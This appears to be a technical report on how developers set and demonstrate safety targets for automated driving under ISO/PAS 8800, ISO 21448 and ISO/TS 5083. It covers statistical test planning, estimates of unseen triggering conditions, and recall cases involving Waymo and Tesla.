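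In its defence, ISO/PAS 8800 openly leaves risk analysis to other documents, and a single method would hardly suit both a stop-sign detector and a battery estimator. Werling and colleagues also accept that the problem mostly disappears at Level 2 and below, where the driver can step in. At those levels, a developer can test the whole vehicle against a modest target, such as one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours. The objection still holds for Level 3 and above, because a team can follow every step of ISO/PAS 8800 with a target that is far too lenient.

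Werling and colleagues propose to build the car from redundant parts, measure how often each part fails and calculate the risk for the vehicle. In their simplified example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of three sensors detect the person. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Because a sample can be lucky, they estimate the failure probabilities slightly higher, as p₁ = 1/1,002, p₂ = 2/1,002 and p₃ = 3/1,002. If the failures are independent, the probability that the car does not brake is

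p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011.

Testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same figure. The formula can also be used in reverse to find the missing target, which is the failure rate allowed for each sensor. With three equally good sensors, p is about three times the square of one sensor's failure probability. If the car may fail at most once in 100,000 encounters, each sensor may therefore fail at most about 1.8 times in 1,000.

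This result assumes that the sensors fail independently, which is false if they share a triggering condition. Suppose that dense spray blinds all three sensors in one encounter out of 10,000. The car then fails about ten times as often as calculated, and a sample of 1,000 encounters has about a 90% chance of containing no such case. Werling and colleagues describe the calculation that assumes independence as a first analysis, and their framework includes a separate step for dependent failures. The search for common triggers therefore matters as much for setting a target as for meeting it. MoSAFE, the method of Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2024), addresses another part of the problem by using a model of the system to derive limits on errors for one scenario.

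Neither approach helps much if one large network turns camera images directly into driving commands, because there is no separate detector to set a target for. Chen and colleagues, one of whom works at the self-driving company Wayve, apply their assurance method to such end-to-end systems. They note that a justification based on standards alone is difficult for these systems because no validated standards for the technology exist yet.

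### ISO/TS 5083 and the revision

Chen and colleagues describe ISO/TS 5083 as an overarching safety framework for automated driving, particularly at Levels 3 and 4, that builds on ISO 26262 and includes the principles of SOTIF. ISO describes its Annex B, on AI, as an application of ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving systems. The slides *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) give the annex's title as "Safety and cybersecurity for AI – application to automated driving systems". ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the analysis of hazards and risks to other documents, including ISO/TS 5083. A developer of a driverless car would therefore use ISO/TS 5083 both to find out what the vehicle must achieve and to apply ISO/PAS 8800 to the learned components.

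ISO/PAS 8800 will not keep its present form. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, and the plan for its successor then changed. The ISO record lists two proposed parts, both now abandoned, that would again have been Publicly Available Specifications. The entry for one of them, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, dates from 16 March 2026. ISO had already received a proposal on 3 March for a Part 1 that would be a full International Standard. The committee thus seems to have replaced the first plan with a more ambitious one, which led to the two projects registered in October.

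The future Part 2 will contain the life cycle and general requirements that do not depend on the type of AI or its use. According to ISO, later parts can add detail for particular methods, such as machine learning, and for particular applications. ISO describes the current document as focused mainly on machine learning, so some of its guidance on datasets and training may move to a later part.

Two supporting technical reports have been under way since 2 June 2026. DIN's project pages for them are *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. Worked examples with complete numbers, from the vehicle's acceptable risk down to a detector's error rate, would do much to answer BMW's objection.

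## Estimating the risk that remains from known and unknown scenarios

Before recommending a function for release under ISO 21448, the developer must show that the known hazardous scenarios are rare enough or mild enough (Clause 10), and that the same is true of hazardous scenarios nobody has identified (Clause 11). Reichenbächer and colleagues explain that developers evaluate the risk from known scenarios explicitly but rely on statistics-based testing for the unknown ones.

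For a known scenario, such as a car that brakes for a certain kind of sign in low sun, engineers can estimate how often it occurs, how often the car gets it wrong and what harm follows. A low average risk is not enough, because Clause 7, as quoted by Putze and colleagues, also requires that no known scenario lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users. A car that rarely hits anyone but regularly overlooks people in wheelchairs would fail this condition.

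Nobody can estimate the frequency of a scenario that nobody has thought of. For Clause 11, engineers therefore have to expose the car to a representative range of conditions, count what goes wrong and calculate how high the true rate of such events could still be. The risks from known and unknown scenarios add up, so if known triggers already account for the whole acceptable rate, any risk from unknown ones takes the total above it.

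### From an acceptable risk to a test target

To argue that a function meets its acceptance criterion, a developer needs a validation target, a value that tests can measure. ISO's example of a criterion is one accident per X kilometres, and its example of a target is an endurance run of Y hours without hazardous behaviour. The criterion can also be qualitative. For example, a developer might accept an unwanted nudge from a lane-keeping assistant if it disturbs the car no more than a gust of side wind that drivers are known to handle.

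ISO lists several ways to justify a criterion. The new system might have to prevent more harm than it causes (a positive risk balance), or be at least as safe as existing systems. Betschinske and colleagues work through ISO's example of automatic emergency braking, where unintended braking must be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. They divide the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. To use invented numbers, if vehicles in a country drive 700 billion kilometres a year and have 140,000 such collisions, there is one collision per 5 million kilometres or, at an average of 50 km/h, one per 100,000 hours.

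The comparison is strict because most unintended braking does not cause a collision, but it is also lenient because emergency braking cannot prevent every rear-end collision. If it prevents only half of them, a system that caused as many collisions as humans do would do more harm than good. Betschinske and colleagues suggest an extra factor to correct for this.

ISO also shows how to start from a limit on harm and calculate the permitted rate of hazardous behaviour. The formula is

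A = R × P(E) × P(C) × P(S),

where A is the acceptable rate of harm and R the rate of hazardous behaviour. P(E) is the probability that someone is in a position to be harmed, P(C) the probability that nobody can then prevent the accident, and P(S) the probability that the accident is severe enough to count. Suppose the limit is one injury per 10 million hours. A vehicle is close behind in one case out of ten, its driver cannot stop in time in one of five such cases, and half of the resulting collisions injure someone. The product of the three probabilities is 0.01, so the car may brake without cause once per 100,000 hours.

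### How much event-free driving is enough

Suppose that a car behaves hazardously with probability p in each of n independent trials. The probability that it gets through all of them without an event is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p for which this probability is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

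p ≈ 3/n.

If 1,000 trials pass without an event, the true probability could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. The bound does not depend on what the trials are, so it also applies to prompts sent to a language model.

The same reasoning applies to driving time. If hazardous behaviours occur independently at a constant rate R, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−RT), which falls to 5% when T is about 3/R. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 100,000 hours therefore requires about 300,000 hours without one. A hundred test cars, each driving eight hours a day, would take a little over a year to cover those hours.

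A developer can also plan a longer test that a car can pass even if some events occur. The table gives the hours needed to support the same limit with 95% confidence, and the chance that a car whose event rate is a fifth of the permitted rate would pass.

| Events allowed | Hours needed | Chance that a car five times better than the limit passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 300,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 75% |
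| 2 | 630,000 | 87% |
| 3 | 775,000 | 93% |

The event-free test is the shortest, but it fails many good cars. A developer who expects the car to be only slightly better than the limit should plan a longer test or improve the car first.

The developer has to choose the row before the test begins. If a team plans a test of 300,000 hours but would extend it to 474,000 after one event, a car exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing at the first stage and another 2.6% chance at the second, which raises the error rate from 5% to 7.6%. Betschinske and colleagues therefore rule out extensions. After a failed test, the developer has to start again, with a modified system if the event was severe enough. If the modifications achieve nothing, a car exactly at the limit would still have a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten separate tests, so a safety case should also report the tests that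 the car failed.

The standard does not fix the confidence level, and the example in its annex uses only 67%. At that level, 111,000 event-free hours are enough to demonstrate the same limit, whereas 99% confidence requires about 461,000. These figures differ only because of the confidence level, so anyone comparing two manufacturers' targets needs to know it as well as the hours.

The confidence level limits the probability that a car which is too dangerous will pass the test, and is easily mistaken for the probability that a car which has passed is safe enough. To calculate the second probability, an engineer needs Bayesian statistics, which combine the test result with a prior, a statement of how plausible each possible rate was beforehand. A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, again leads to a requirement of 300,000 hours. Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, gives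 more weight to rates near zero and reduces the requirement to about 192,000 hours. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to justify a different one. That seems sensible, because otherwise a developer could avoid about 108,000 hours of driving by choosing a different prior.

#### The limits of counting miles

Researchers have long known that the required distances become impractical for rare accidents. A standard reference is Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), which calculates how many miles it would take to demonstrate that autonomous vehicles are reliable. If human drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, an automated car would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would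 need almost 14 years to cover that distance.

By then, the developer would have replaced the software many times, and the early miles might provide little evidence about the current version. Engineers commonly replay recorded sensor data through new software, but Betschinske and colleagues point out that a new sensor or mounting position can make the recordings unrepresentative.

The draft of ISO/TS 5083, the safety framework for automated driving, suggested that about as much real-world driving "seems appropriate" for Level 3 systems as for current Level 2 systems. That amount is feasible, but a Level 3 car has no driver watching the road, so its acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour is presumably much lower. The same number of hours then supports less of the safety claim, and the developer needs other evidence for the rest.

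### Splitting the risk into parts

One way to reduce the driving is to divide the rate of hazardous behaviour into two factors:

rate of hazardous behaviour = rate of the trigger × probability that the car mishandles it.

Suppose a car meets a trigger once per 100 hours and mishandles one in 1,000 of those encounters. This again gives one hazardous behaviour per 100,000 hours. Under the zero-failure bound, about 3,000 encounters without a failure would support the one-in-1,000 figure. A team that can stage an encounter every five minutes on a test track needs 250 hours instead of 300,000.

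Testing takes less time only because the trigger is staged. On ordinary roads, the car would have to drive for 300,000 hours to encounter the trigger 3,000 times, so splitting the formula in two would not shorten the test by itself.

The rate of the trigger is also uncertain. Betschinske and colleagues report that the standard adds the error probabilities of the two estimates, so a team that wants 95% confidence overall can make each estimate with 97.5% confidence. Suppose test cars met the trigger 50 times in 5,000 hours. The observed rate is one per 100 hours, but its 97.5% upper limit is about 1.3 per 100 hours. The car is then allowed to mishandle only one encounter in about 1,300, and showing this with 97.5% confidence takes around 4,900 staged encounters instead of 3,000.

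#### Staged encounters have to represent real ones

The calculation is valid only if the staged encounters resemble real ones in every respect that affects the outcome. Suppose the trigger is a pedestrian against low sun, and every test uses the same dummy in a dark coat. If one pedestrian in ten wears a pale coat and the car misses one in 20 of those, it mishandles at least one real encounter in 200, which is five times the limit. The car could still complete 3,000 runs with the dummy without a failure. Repeating the same run also adds little, because the runs are not independent.

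The staged encounters do not have to occur in the same proportions as on the road, as long as the team knows both sets of proportions. With *importance sampling*, testers include more of the difficult cases and then weight each result to compensate. Suppose that it rains in 1% of real encounters but in half of 1,000 tests. Each test in rain gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If the car fails ten tests, all in rain, it has failed one test in 100, but its estimated failure probability on the road is 10 × 0.02/1,000, or one in 5,000.

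Importance sampling works well in a simulator with a few variables. It is much harder for real test drives, because many features of a route could affect the car, and Betschinske and colleagues found no published example of its use for such drives. They also warn against choosing routes based only on a correlation. If a car has often failed on one road, the cause may be the road or the time of day when the test drivers used it.

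#### Counting events that come before the hazardous behaviour

Some hazardous behaviours have a more frequent precursor that developers can count instead. An emergency braking system brakes without cause only after it falsely predicts a collision, and most of these false predictions disappear before the system acts. If one in 100 leads to braking, a limit of one unintended braking per 100,000 hours becomes a limit of one false prediction per 1,000 hours, which a team can check much sooner.

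But establishing the figure of one in 100 also takes a lot of data. Betschinske and colleagues discuss a proposal to run the current software on recordings from earlier vehicles. The older sensors, though, may have produced different false predictions, some of them more likely to lead to braking. The developer would have to show that the two kinds of data are equivalent, and there is no established method for that.

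### What is wrong with the standard's calculation

Putze and colleagues criticise ISO 21448 for not requiring developers to quantify risk in any of its clauses on hazards, triggering conditions or the test strategy, although its main examples of acceptance criteria are quantitative. In the first risk evaluation, developers also leave out how often people are exposed to a hazard and consider only whether severity and controllability are zero. Putze and colleagues object that a hazard judged "controllable in general" still has some probability of causing harm. They note that ISO 26262 has several grades for the same factors, and they find no explanation of why a simpler scheme should be enough for automated cars.

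They raise three objections to the formula that turns a limit on harm into a limit on behaviour. First, the probabilities leave out some of the conditions they depend on. Heavy rain, for instance, can both trigger the braking and make it harder for the following driver to stop, so an average over all weather would underestimate the risk from this trigger.

The second objection is that the formula allows for only one hazardous behaviour. In the ice-plate example, the car can harm its passengers by following the truck too closely or by swerving badly when a plate falls. Each behaviour has its own trigger, and the developer has to add the risks. Ten triggers that each meet a limit of one hazardous behaviour per 100,000 hours could together produce one every 10,000 hours.

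Thirdly, the annex assumes that the probabilities are known from field data, as if they were the same for every car. But an automated car influences which situations it gets into. If its route planner prefers motorways, it will spend more time behind trucks, and statistics from human drivers will underestimate how often it encounters falling ice. Each probability needs evidence for the system in question, or at least a reason why the difference from human drivers does not matter.

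Their corrected version adds up the risk over every combination of a triggering condition T, a hazardous behaviour B and a hazardous event E that can lead to the harm H:

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(H | E, B, T).

The vertical bar means "given", so P(B | T) is the probability of the hazardous behaviour once the trigger is present. The sum is an upper limit because it counts an accident twice if two combinations occur at once. Developers can correct for the overlap, but they then have to estimate more probabilities.

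This version is better, although it makes the developer's work harder because each term needs its own estimate. It also assumes, as Putze and colleagues state, that the harm arises only from identified combinations. A trigger missing from the list adds nothing to the sum, however dangerous it is. The formula therefore applies to the evaluation of known scenarios in Clause 10 but cannot settle the evaluation of unknown scenarios in Clause 11.

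By contrast, an endurance run without events gives little information about any particular trigger. But if the driving is representative, it puts an upper bound on the rate of hazardous behaviour from all triggers together, including those nobody has thought of. This is a good reason to keep some endurance driving even when staged tests are much cheaper.

### Other ways to reduce the driving

Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten approaches to reducing the amount of test driving, including the two ways of splitting the risk described above. These are five of the others:

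| Approach | How it could save driving | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sequential testing | The team evaluates the results continuously and may stop at any time | The shortest possible test is rarely shorter |
| Knowledge from earlier vehicles | A Bayesian prior takes account of it | An accepted way to turn this knowledge into a prior |
| Extreme value analysis | The team estimates the rate of collisions from near misses | Rules for measuring how near a miss was |
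| Replay of old recordings | New software processes data from earlier drives | Proof that the data suits new sensors |
| Scenario-based testing | The team tests selected situations, often in simulation | Agreed thresholds for how many situations are enough |

Sequential testing avoids the problem of the extended test because its rules account for repeated looks at the data. If some events occur, the team doesn't have to start again each time. But it does little to shorten the test for a very good car. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, for a 1% risk of passing a bad system, a sequential test can be shorter than the event-free test only if it is allowed to wrongly reject a good system more than about 92% of the time.

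Extreme value analysis looks more promising. If a car often passes pedestrians at two metres, sometimes at one metre and rarely at half a metre, a statistical model can extend the pattern to zero, where the car hits someone. In studies of recorded driving, the method gave results consistent with traffic statistics and needed much less distance than an event-free test, but the results depended heavily on the chosen measure of danger. The method could fail for a car whose detector tracks nearly every pedestrian perfectly and never sees the rest, since there may be no near misses from which to predict a collision.

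Betschinske and colleagues conclude that none of the ten approaches is both widely accepted and fully worked out, and that none can completely replace driving on real roads. They acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) consider two questions still open: when scenario-based testing should stop, and how much risk then remains.

### Reasoning about triggers that nobody has seen

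A log of the triggers a car has met contains some information about those it has not met. If nearly every new entry repeats an earlier one, the car has probably met most of the common triggers. If many entries are the only ones of their kind, there are probably many more kinds it has not met.

Suppose that test cars have logged 200 encounters with triggering conditions of 22 kinds:

| Times the kind appears in the log | Number of kinds | Encounters |
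| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 80 | 1 | 80 |
| 85 | 1 | 85 |

The *Good–Turing estimate* is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of encounters. Here it is 10/200, so about 5% of future encounters should be of a kind not yet in the log. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) recounts that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the idea while working on German ciphers during the Second World War. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains the problem as estimating the chance that the next ball drawn from an urn has a colour that has not yet appeared.

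The estimate depends on the kinds seen only once because an encounter of such a kind would have been new if it had come last. In this log of 200 encounters, ten are of a kind that does not appear among the other 199. So if each encounter in turn had been the latest one, it would have been new in 10 cases out of 200. The next real encounter should be new about as often, or very slightly less often because the log is one entry longer.

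A related formula, the Good–Toulmin estimate, predicts how many new kinds a longer log would contain. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes both. If the log doubles in length, the predicted number of new kinds is the number seen once, minus the number seen twice, plus the number seen three times, and so on. In the example, this is 10 − 6 + 3 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 6, so the next 200 encounters should reveal about six new kinds. A team can use this to decide whether another season of test driving is worth the cost.

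#### From new kinds to risk

The estimate is the probability of meeting a new kind of trigger, not the probability of harm. Suppose the 200 encounters took 2,000 hours, or one every ten hours. If 5% of encounters involve a new kind of trigger, the car meets one about every 200 hours. To stay within one hazardous behaviour per 100,000 hours, it can mishandle at most one in 500 of these, even if the known triggers cause no hazardous behaviour.

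The log is much too small to show that. Even if the car handled its first encounter with each of the 22 kinds correctly, the exact zero-failure calculation rules out only failure probabilities above about 13%. That would still allow about one hazardous behaviour every 1,600 hours. The Good–Turing estimate can therefore show that a team should keep looking, but is hardly enough by itself to establish that the remaining risk is acceptable.

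*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to machine-learning systems by counting conditions that have appeared too rarely as well as those that have never appeared. This makes sense for a learned detector, because a single training image of a stop sign in thick fog helps it little more than having none.

#### What the estimate assumes

*Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* states the main assumption, that the encounters are independent draws from one fixed distribution. For a car, this means that future driving has to resemble the driving in the log. If the test cars drove only in summer, the log may contain very few kinds of encounter seen only once, and the estimate will be close to zero. That estimate would be roughly correct for the next summer but too low for driving in snow.

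The estimate also depends on how finely engineers categorize triggers, as does the number of conditions that a desk analysis finds. With finer categories, more of them appear only once in the log, so the estimate rises even though the car has driven the same roads. Engineers should therefore set the categories before they look at the log, ideally grouping triggers to which the car reacts in much the same way.

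Finally, someone has to notice the encounters. If the camera misses a pedestrian and nothing happens, the car's own log may not record the miss. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) recommends tracking how often surprises occur to gauge how many unknowns remain in automated driving, but adds the condition "Assuming you're really looking". A team that checks only moments when a test driver intervened will find fewer surprises than one that compares the car's perception with data from an independent sensor.

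The estimate is also uncertain because it depends on a small count. With eight or twelve kinds seen once instead of ten, it would be 4% or 6%. If no kinds were seen exactly once, the formula gives zero, but this doesn't mean that there are no unseen kinds left. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, use a count of one in that case, which would give 0.5% for a log of 200.

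### Why guided search distorts the estimates

Computer scientists have tested this kind of reasoning on ordinary software, where they can check the answer by running the program many more times. They use *fuzzing*, in which a tool feeds a program vast numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme treats fuzzing like an ecologist's search for species, with each new path through the program as a new species. He assumes that an input that reveals a new bug also takes a new path, so the probability of discovering a new path is an upper limit on the probability of discovering a new bug.

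If the tool draws its inputs at random from a fixed distribution, the Good–Turing estimate errs on the safe side, but Lee and Böhme show that it can be much too high because one input can reach many new parts of a program at once. In their example, the 100th test enters a long, rarely used branch and raises the number of parts seen only once from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives 10.21, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain at least one such part, which gives three tests and a much more reasonable estimate of 3%. On eight real programs, the original estimate would have made a tester waste about seven times as much time before stopping.

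Road tests can have the same problem. One drive through a snowstorm may add a dozen new kinds of trigger to the log, such as covered lane markings, a blocked radar and drivers who ignore the lanes. These all come from one event, so an engineer who wants to know how often a drive will reveal a new kind of trigger should count drives, not triggers.

With guided search, the estimate of the remaining risk can be dangerously low. A guided fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and makes variations of it, so its later tests come from a different distribution from its earlier ones. The probability of finding a particular error increases as the search approaches it, and an estimate based on the whole history doesn't account for this increase. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this *adaptive bias* and found that the usual estimators substantially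 underestimate the true risk. An engineer who relied on them might stop testing too early, when reaching the permitted risk would take a campaign orders of magnitude longer.

The existing corrections are not yet accurate. Lee and Böhme tested three estimators designed for guided fuzzing on the same eight programs. One uses only the tests run since the tool last added an input to its collection. Its estimates were too low by a factor of at least 100 for every program, and by about 2,600 on average. Another estimator's results were about 70 times too high on average, and those from their own improved version were about 33 times too high. An estimate that is too high at least leads to more testing, but an error this large would make it nearly useless for showing that a car meets a limit.

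Guided search for triggering conditions has the same weakness. Suppose a search finds that a car brakes for signs on bends in low sun, then uses 190 of its 200 tests on variations of that scene. If only two kinds of triggering condition appear exactly once in the results, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next test reveals a new kind is 1%. But this estimate applies only to further tests chosen in the same way. On the road, the car will also meet fog, trailers and wet concrete, which the search has hardly tried.

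The zero-failure bound fails for a similar reason. If a guided search runs 3,000 tests without a failure, testers cannot calculate an upper limit on the failure rate on the road, because the search may have spent all its tests in one harmless region. Near the scenes it explored, the result may still be stronger evidence than 3,000 random tests, since the search was designed to cause failures. If the search does find failures, importance weights could convert their share among the tests into a rate for the road only if the testers knew how likely the search was to choose each test, and that probability changes with every result.

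Developers can still use both kinds of testing if they keep the results separate. They can use guided search to find triggers and improve the car until the search finds nothing more. Then they can freeze the software and test it on a fresh random sample that reflects real driving. They should use only the results from the random sample to calculate the failure rate. If those results lead to another software change, the developers need a new sample, because they have now fitted the car to the old one.

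## Finding triggering conditions after release

A fleet in daily use soon drives further than any test fleet, so some triggering conditions are found only after release. Clause 13 of ISO 21448 covers this period in two main parts, one on topics for observation and one on the process for evaluating and resolving SOTIF issues.

The earlier clauses largely determine what a developer needs to monitor. This includes hazardous behaviour that nobody predicted, known triggers that occur more often than the analysis assumed, and changes on the roads. It also includes remote assistance, which the standard covers when it can lead to a hazard. To assess an issue, engineers have to identify the trigger and the insufficiency and compare the risk with the acceptance criterion. If the risk is too high, they can use the options in Clause 8, which include modifying the system and restricting the function.

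For learned components, Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers field data collection, field risk evaluation and countermeasures. In the same clause, ISO calls for periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument and treats retraining, revalidation, renewed approval and redeployment as one sequence. Retraining makes sense only if the weakness lies in the learned component. It is also slow because the team needs new data and new tests, so a serious danger usually requires a restriction first.

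### Four cases

The first three cases concern Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its recalls are mostly software updates or operating restrictions, which it can apply without waiting for customers because it owns the cars. The fourth case concerns Tesla's driver assistance. Manufacturers write the recall reports, and the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), publishes them. The reports do not use ISO's vocabulary, so the table's classification is an interpretation.

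| Case | Triggering condition | Insufficiency | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School buses, 2025 | A stopped school bus that the car seems to be obstructing | Mainly specification | Staying stopped takes priority |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Deep water on a road with a higher speed limit | Specification | A narrower ODD as an interim remedy |
| Freeway works, spring 2026 | Closed ramps and lanes, sometimes with another hazard nearby | Both kinds | Recognition, priorities and speed |
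| Tesla in poor visibility | Sun glare, fog or airborne dust | Performance, perhaps also specification | No recall as of July 2026 |

#### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to a software release of 20 August, which changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions.

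An older feature is designed to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes misclassified a waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path. The misclassification is the output insufficiency, and passing the bus is the hazardous behaviour. Neither the feature nor the new predictions alone would have caused the car to pass the bus, so this is close to a textbook multiple-point insufficiency. No collisions occurred. Harm would also have required a child in the car's path whom the car failed to detect.

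Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. On 30 October, the company decided to issue an urgent update, which it installed between 5 and 17 November. Remaining stopped for the bus now takes priority over getting out of the way, so a false prediction should no longer be enough to make the car move.

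The trigger was foreseeable. School buses are an ordinary part of American traffic, and anyone who had listed the rules that depend on the predictions would have found this one. Replaying recorded bus stops through the new software might have exposed it even if no one had made such a list.

Waymo's cars kept driving while its engineers worked on the update. The recall chronology lists no restriction near schools, although one would have been easy to define by time and place. Topka, who directs defect investigations at NHTSA, cited a letter that documented 19 violations in Austin, Texas, and asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at the times in question, as requested. In deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. That comparison is relevant to an acceptance criterion, but it sets a lenient standard where human drivers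 often break the rule.

A later incident in Austin had a different cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on 12 January 2026. The car prompted a remote assistant to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

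The November update probably did not help here, because the car has to stay stopped only while the signals are active, and a person had just told it that they were not. The car could not determine by itself whether they were active, which is a performance insufficiency. A design that lets a single wrong answer release the car arguably also has an insufficiency of specification. A second check before the car moves would make such errors rarer, but more cars would block the street.

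NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had counted happened after the update. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that 2,895 cars are under review. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

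#### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept going. The Washington Times (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio, that the flood swept the car away, and that nobody was injured.

The car had already detected the danger and the weakness was in its response, so a better sensor would hardly have helped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) limits the defect to higher-speed roads, so the trigger appears to be the combination of water and road type. That combination is hard to call unforeseeable in Texas, where flash floods are common.

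On the same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. This interim remedy did not change how the cars react to water, so its value depends on how well the company can predict where water will collect. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

In November, Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars had caused traffic jams during a storm because they could not get through flooded streets. Waymo paused the service. Getting stuck is usually less dangerous than driving into deep water, but a car that blocks a street in a storm can hold up an ambulance.

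#### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times in April 2026, five of them on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to make the cars more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The company restricted freeway driving again, this time until it could find and address the root causes.

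NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two reasons. In some cases the car did not recognise the construction zone, and in some it gave too much weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. Retraining might help with recognition, but the wrong priority is a specification problem that more images of cones would not correct. The remedy addressed both problems. It also made the car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, which is useful because the car does not have to be certain.

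Construction zones were a foreseeable trigger, and robotaxis had already driven into wet concrete. The developers may not have foreseen the interaction with another hazard, which is easier to miss in a desk analysis that considers conditions one at a time.

Freeway driving resumed from 25 June, but the June update evidently left part of the problem unsolved. In November, California barred Waymo from its freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the state's motor vehicle department said three cars had entered restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to get past a police car slowing traffic. Days later, Waymo filed two more recalls. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives the total as 4,488 cars and describes the defects as entering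 closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo said it was still developing a remedy for the closed-lane defect.

#### Cameras in poor visibility

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" is a driver-assistance system that a person has to supervise. NHTSA began investigating it in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. The inquiry initially covered about 2.4 million cars, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). By July 2026, it covered about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which relies on the American site Electrek, reports that sun glare, fog or airborne dust had degraded the cameras. The inquiry had reached an engineering analysis, the last step before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall.

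The crashes suggest that the car responded inadequately to a known kind of trigger, since low sun and fog are on nearly every list of potential triggering conditions. NHTSA also demanded material related to an internal Tesla document about radar, which it thinks may show that the company knew the limits of a camera-only system. Tesla had announced in 2021 that it was removing the forward radar from two models.

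A supervising driver may still prevent the crash if the car gives a warning in time. The inquiry therefore also covers a 2024 change that turned the alert for degraded operation from red to yellow and removed its sound. If that change made drivers slower to react, it increased the risk without affecting what the cameras could detect.

### What a case can and cannot show

One well-documented event is enough to show that a triggering condition exists and that the car can mishandle it. The 22 September event showed this for the school buses before anyone had been hurt. Engineers could also use the recording of it to work out the cause.

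Harm alone does not show that a triggering condition occurred. NHTSA is examining a January 2026 collision near a school in Santa Monica, in which a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The child suffered minor injuries. If the car was going too fast for a street where a child might appear, the hidden child activated a functional insufficiency, but if even a careful driver could not have stopped in time, the child may not have activated one. To distinguish these cases, investigators need to know the car's speed, what its sensors could detect and how quickly it reacted.

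Calculating a rate from reported cases also requires knowing the exposure, here the miles driven. In its first school-bus inquiry, NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and inferred that earlier incidents of the same kind were likely. Waymo links 12 citations, from 25 September to 14 November, to the August software. At two million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles.

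This figure is not very informative, because police do not cite every violation and most of those miles involved no school bus. The useful denominator is the number of stopped buses the cars met. If they met 1,200, they were cited at one bus in 100. If they met 120,000, they were cited at one in 10,000. Waymo may be able to count these encounters from its recordings, but outsiders cannot.

The same gap makes it difficult to judge the recall. Suppose that NHTSA's count covers nine school weeks before the update and 36 after it, with the same amount of driving each week. If 60% of the incidents came afterwards, the weekly rate fell by more than half:

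(0.60 / 36) / (0.40 / 9) ≈ 0.38.

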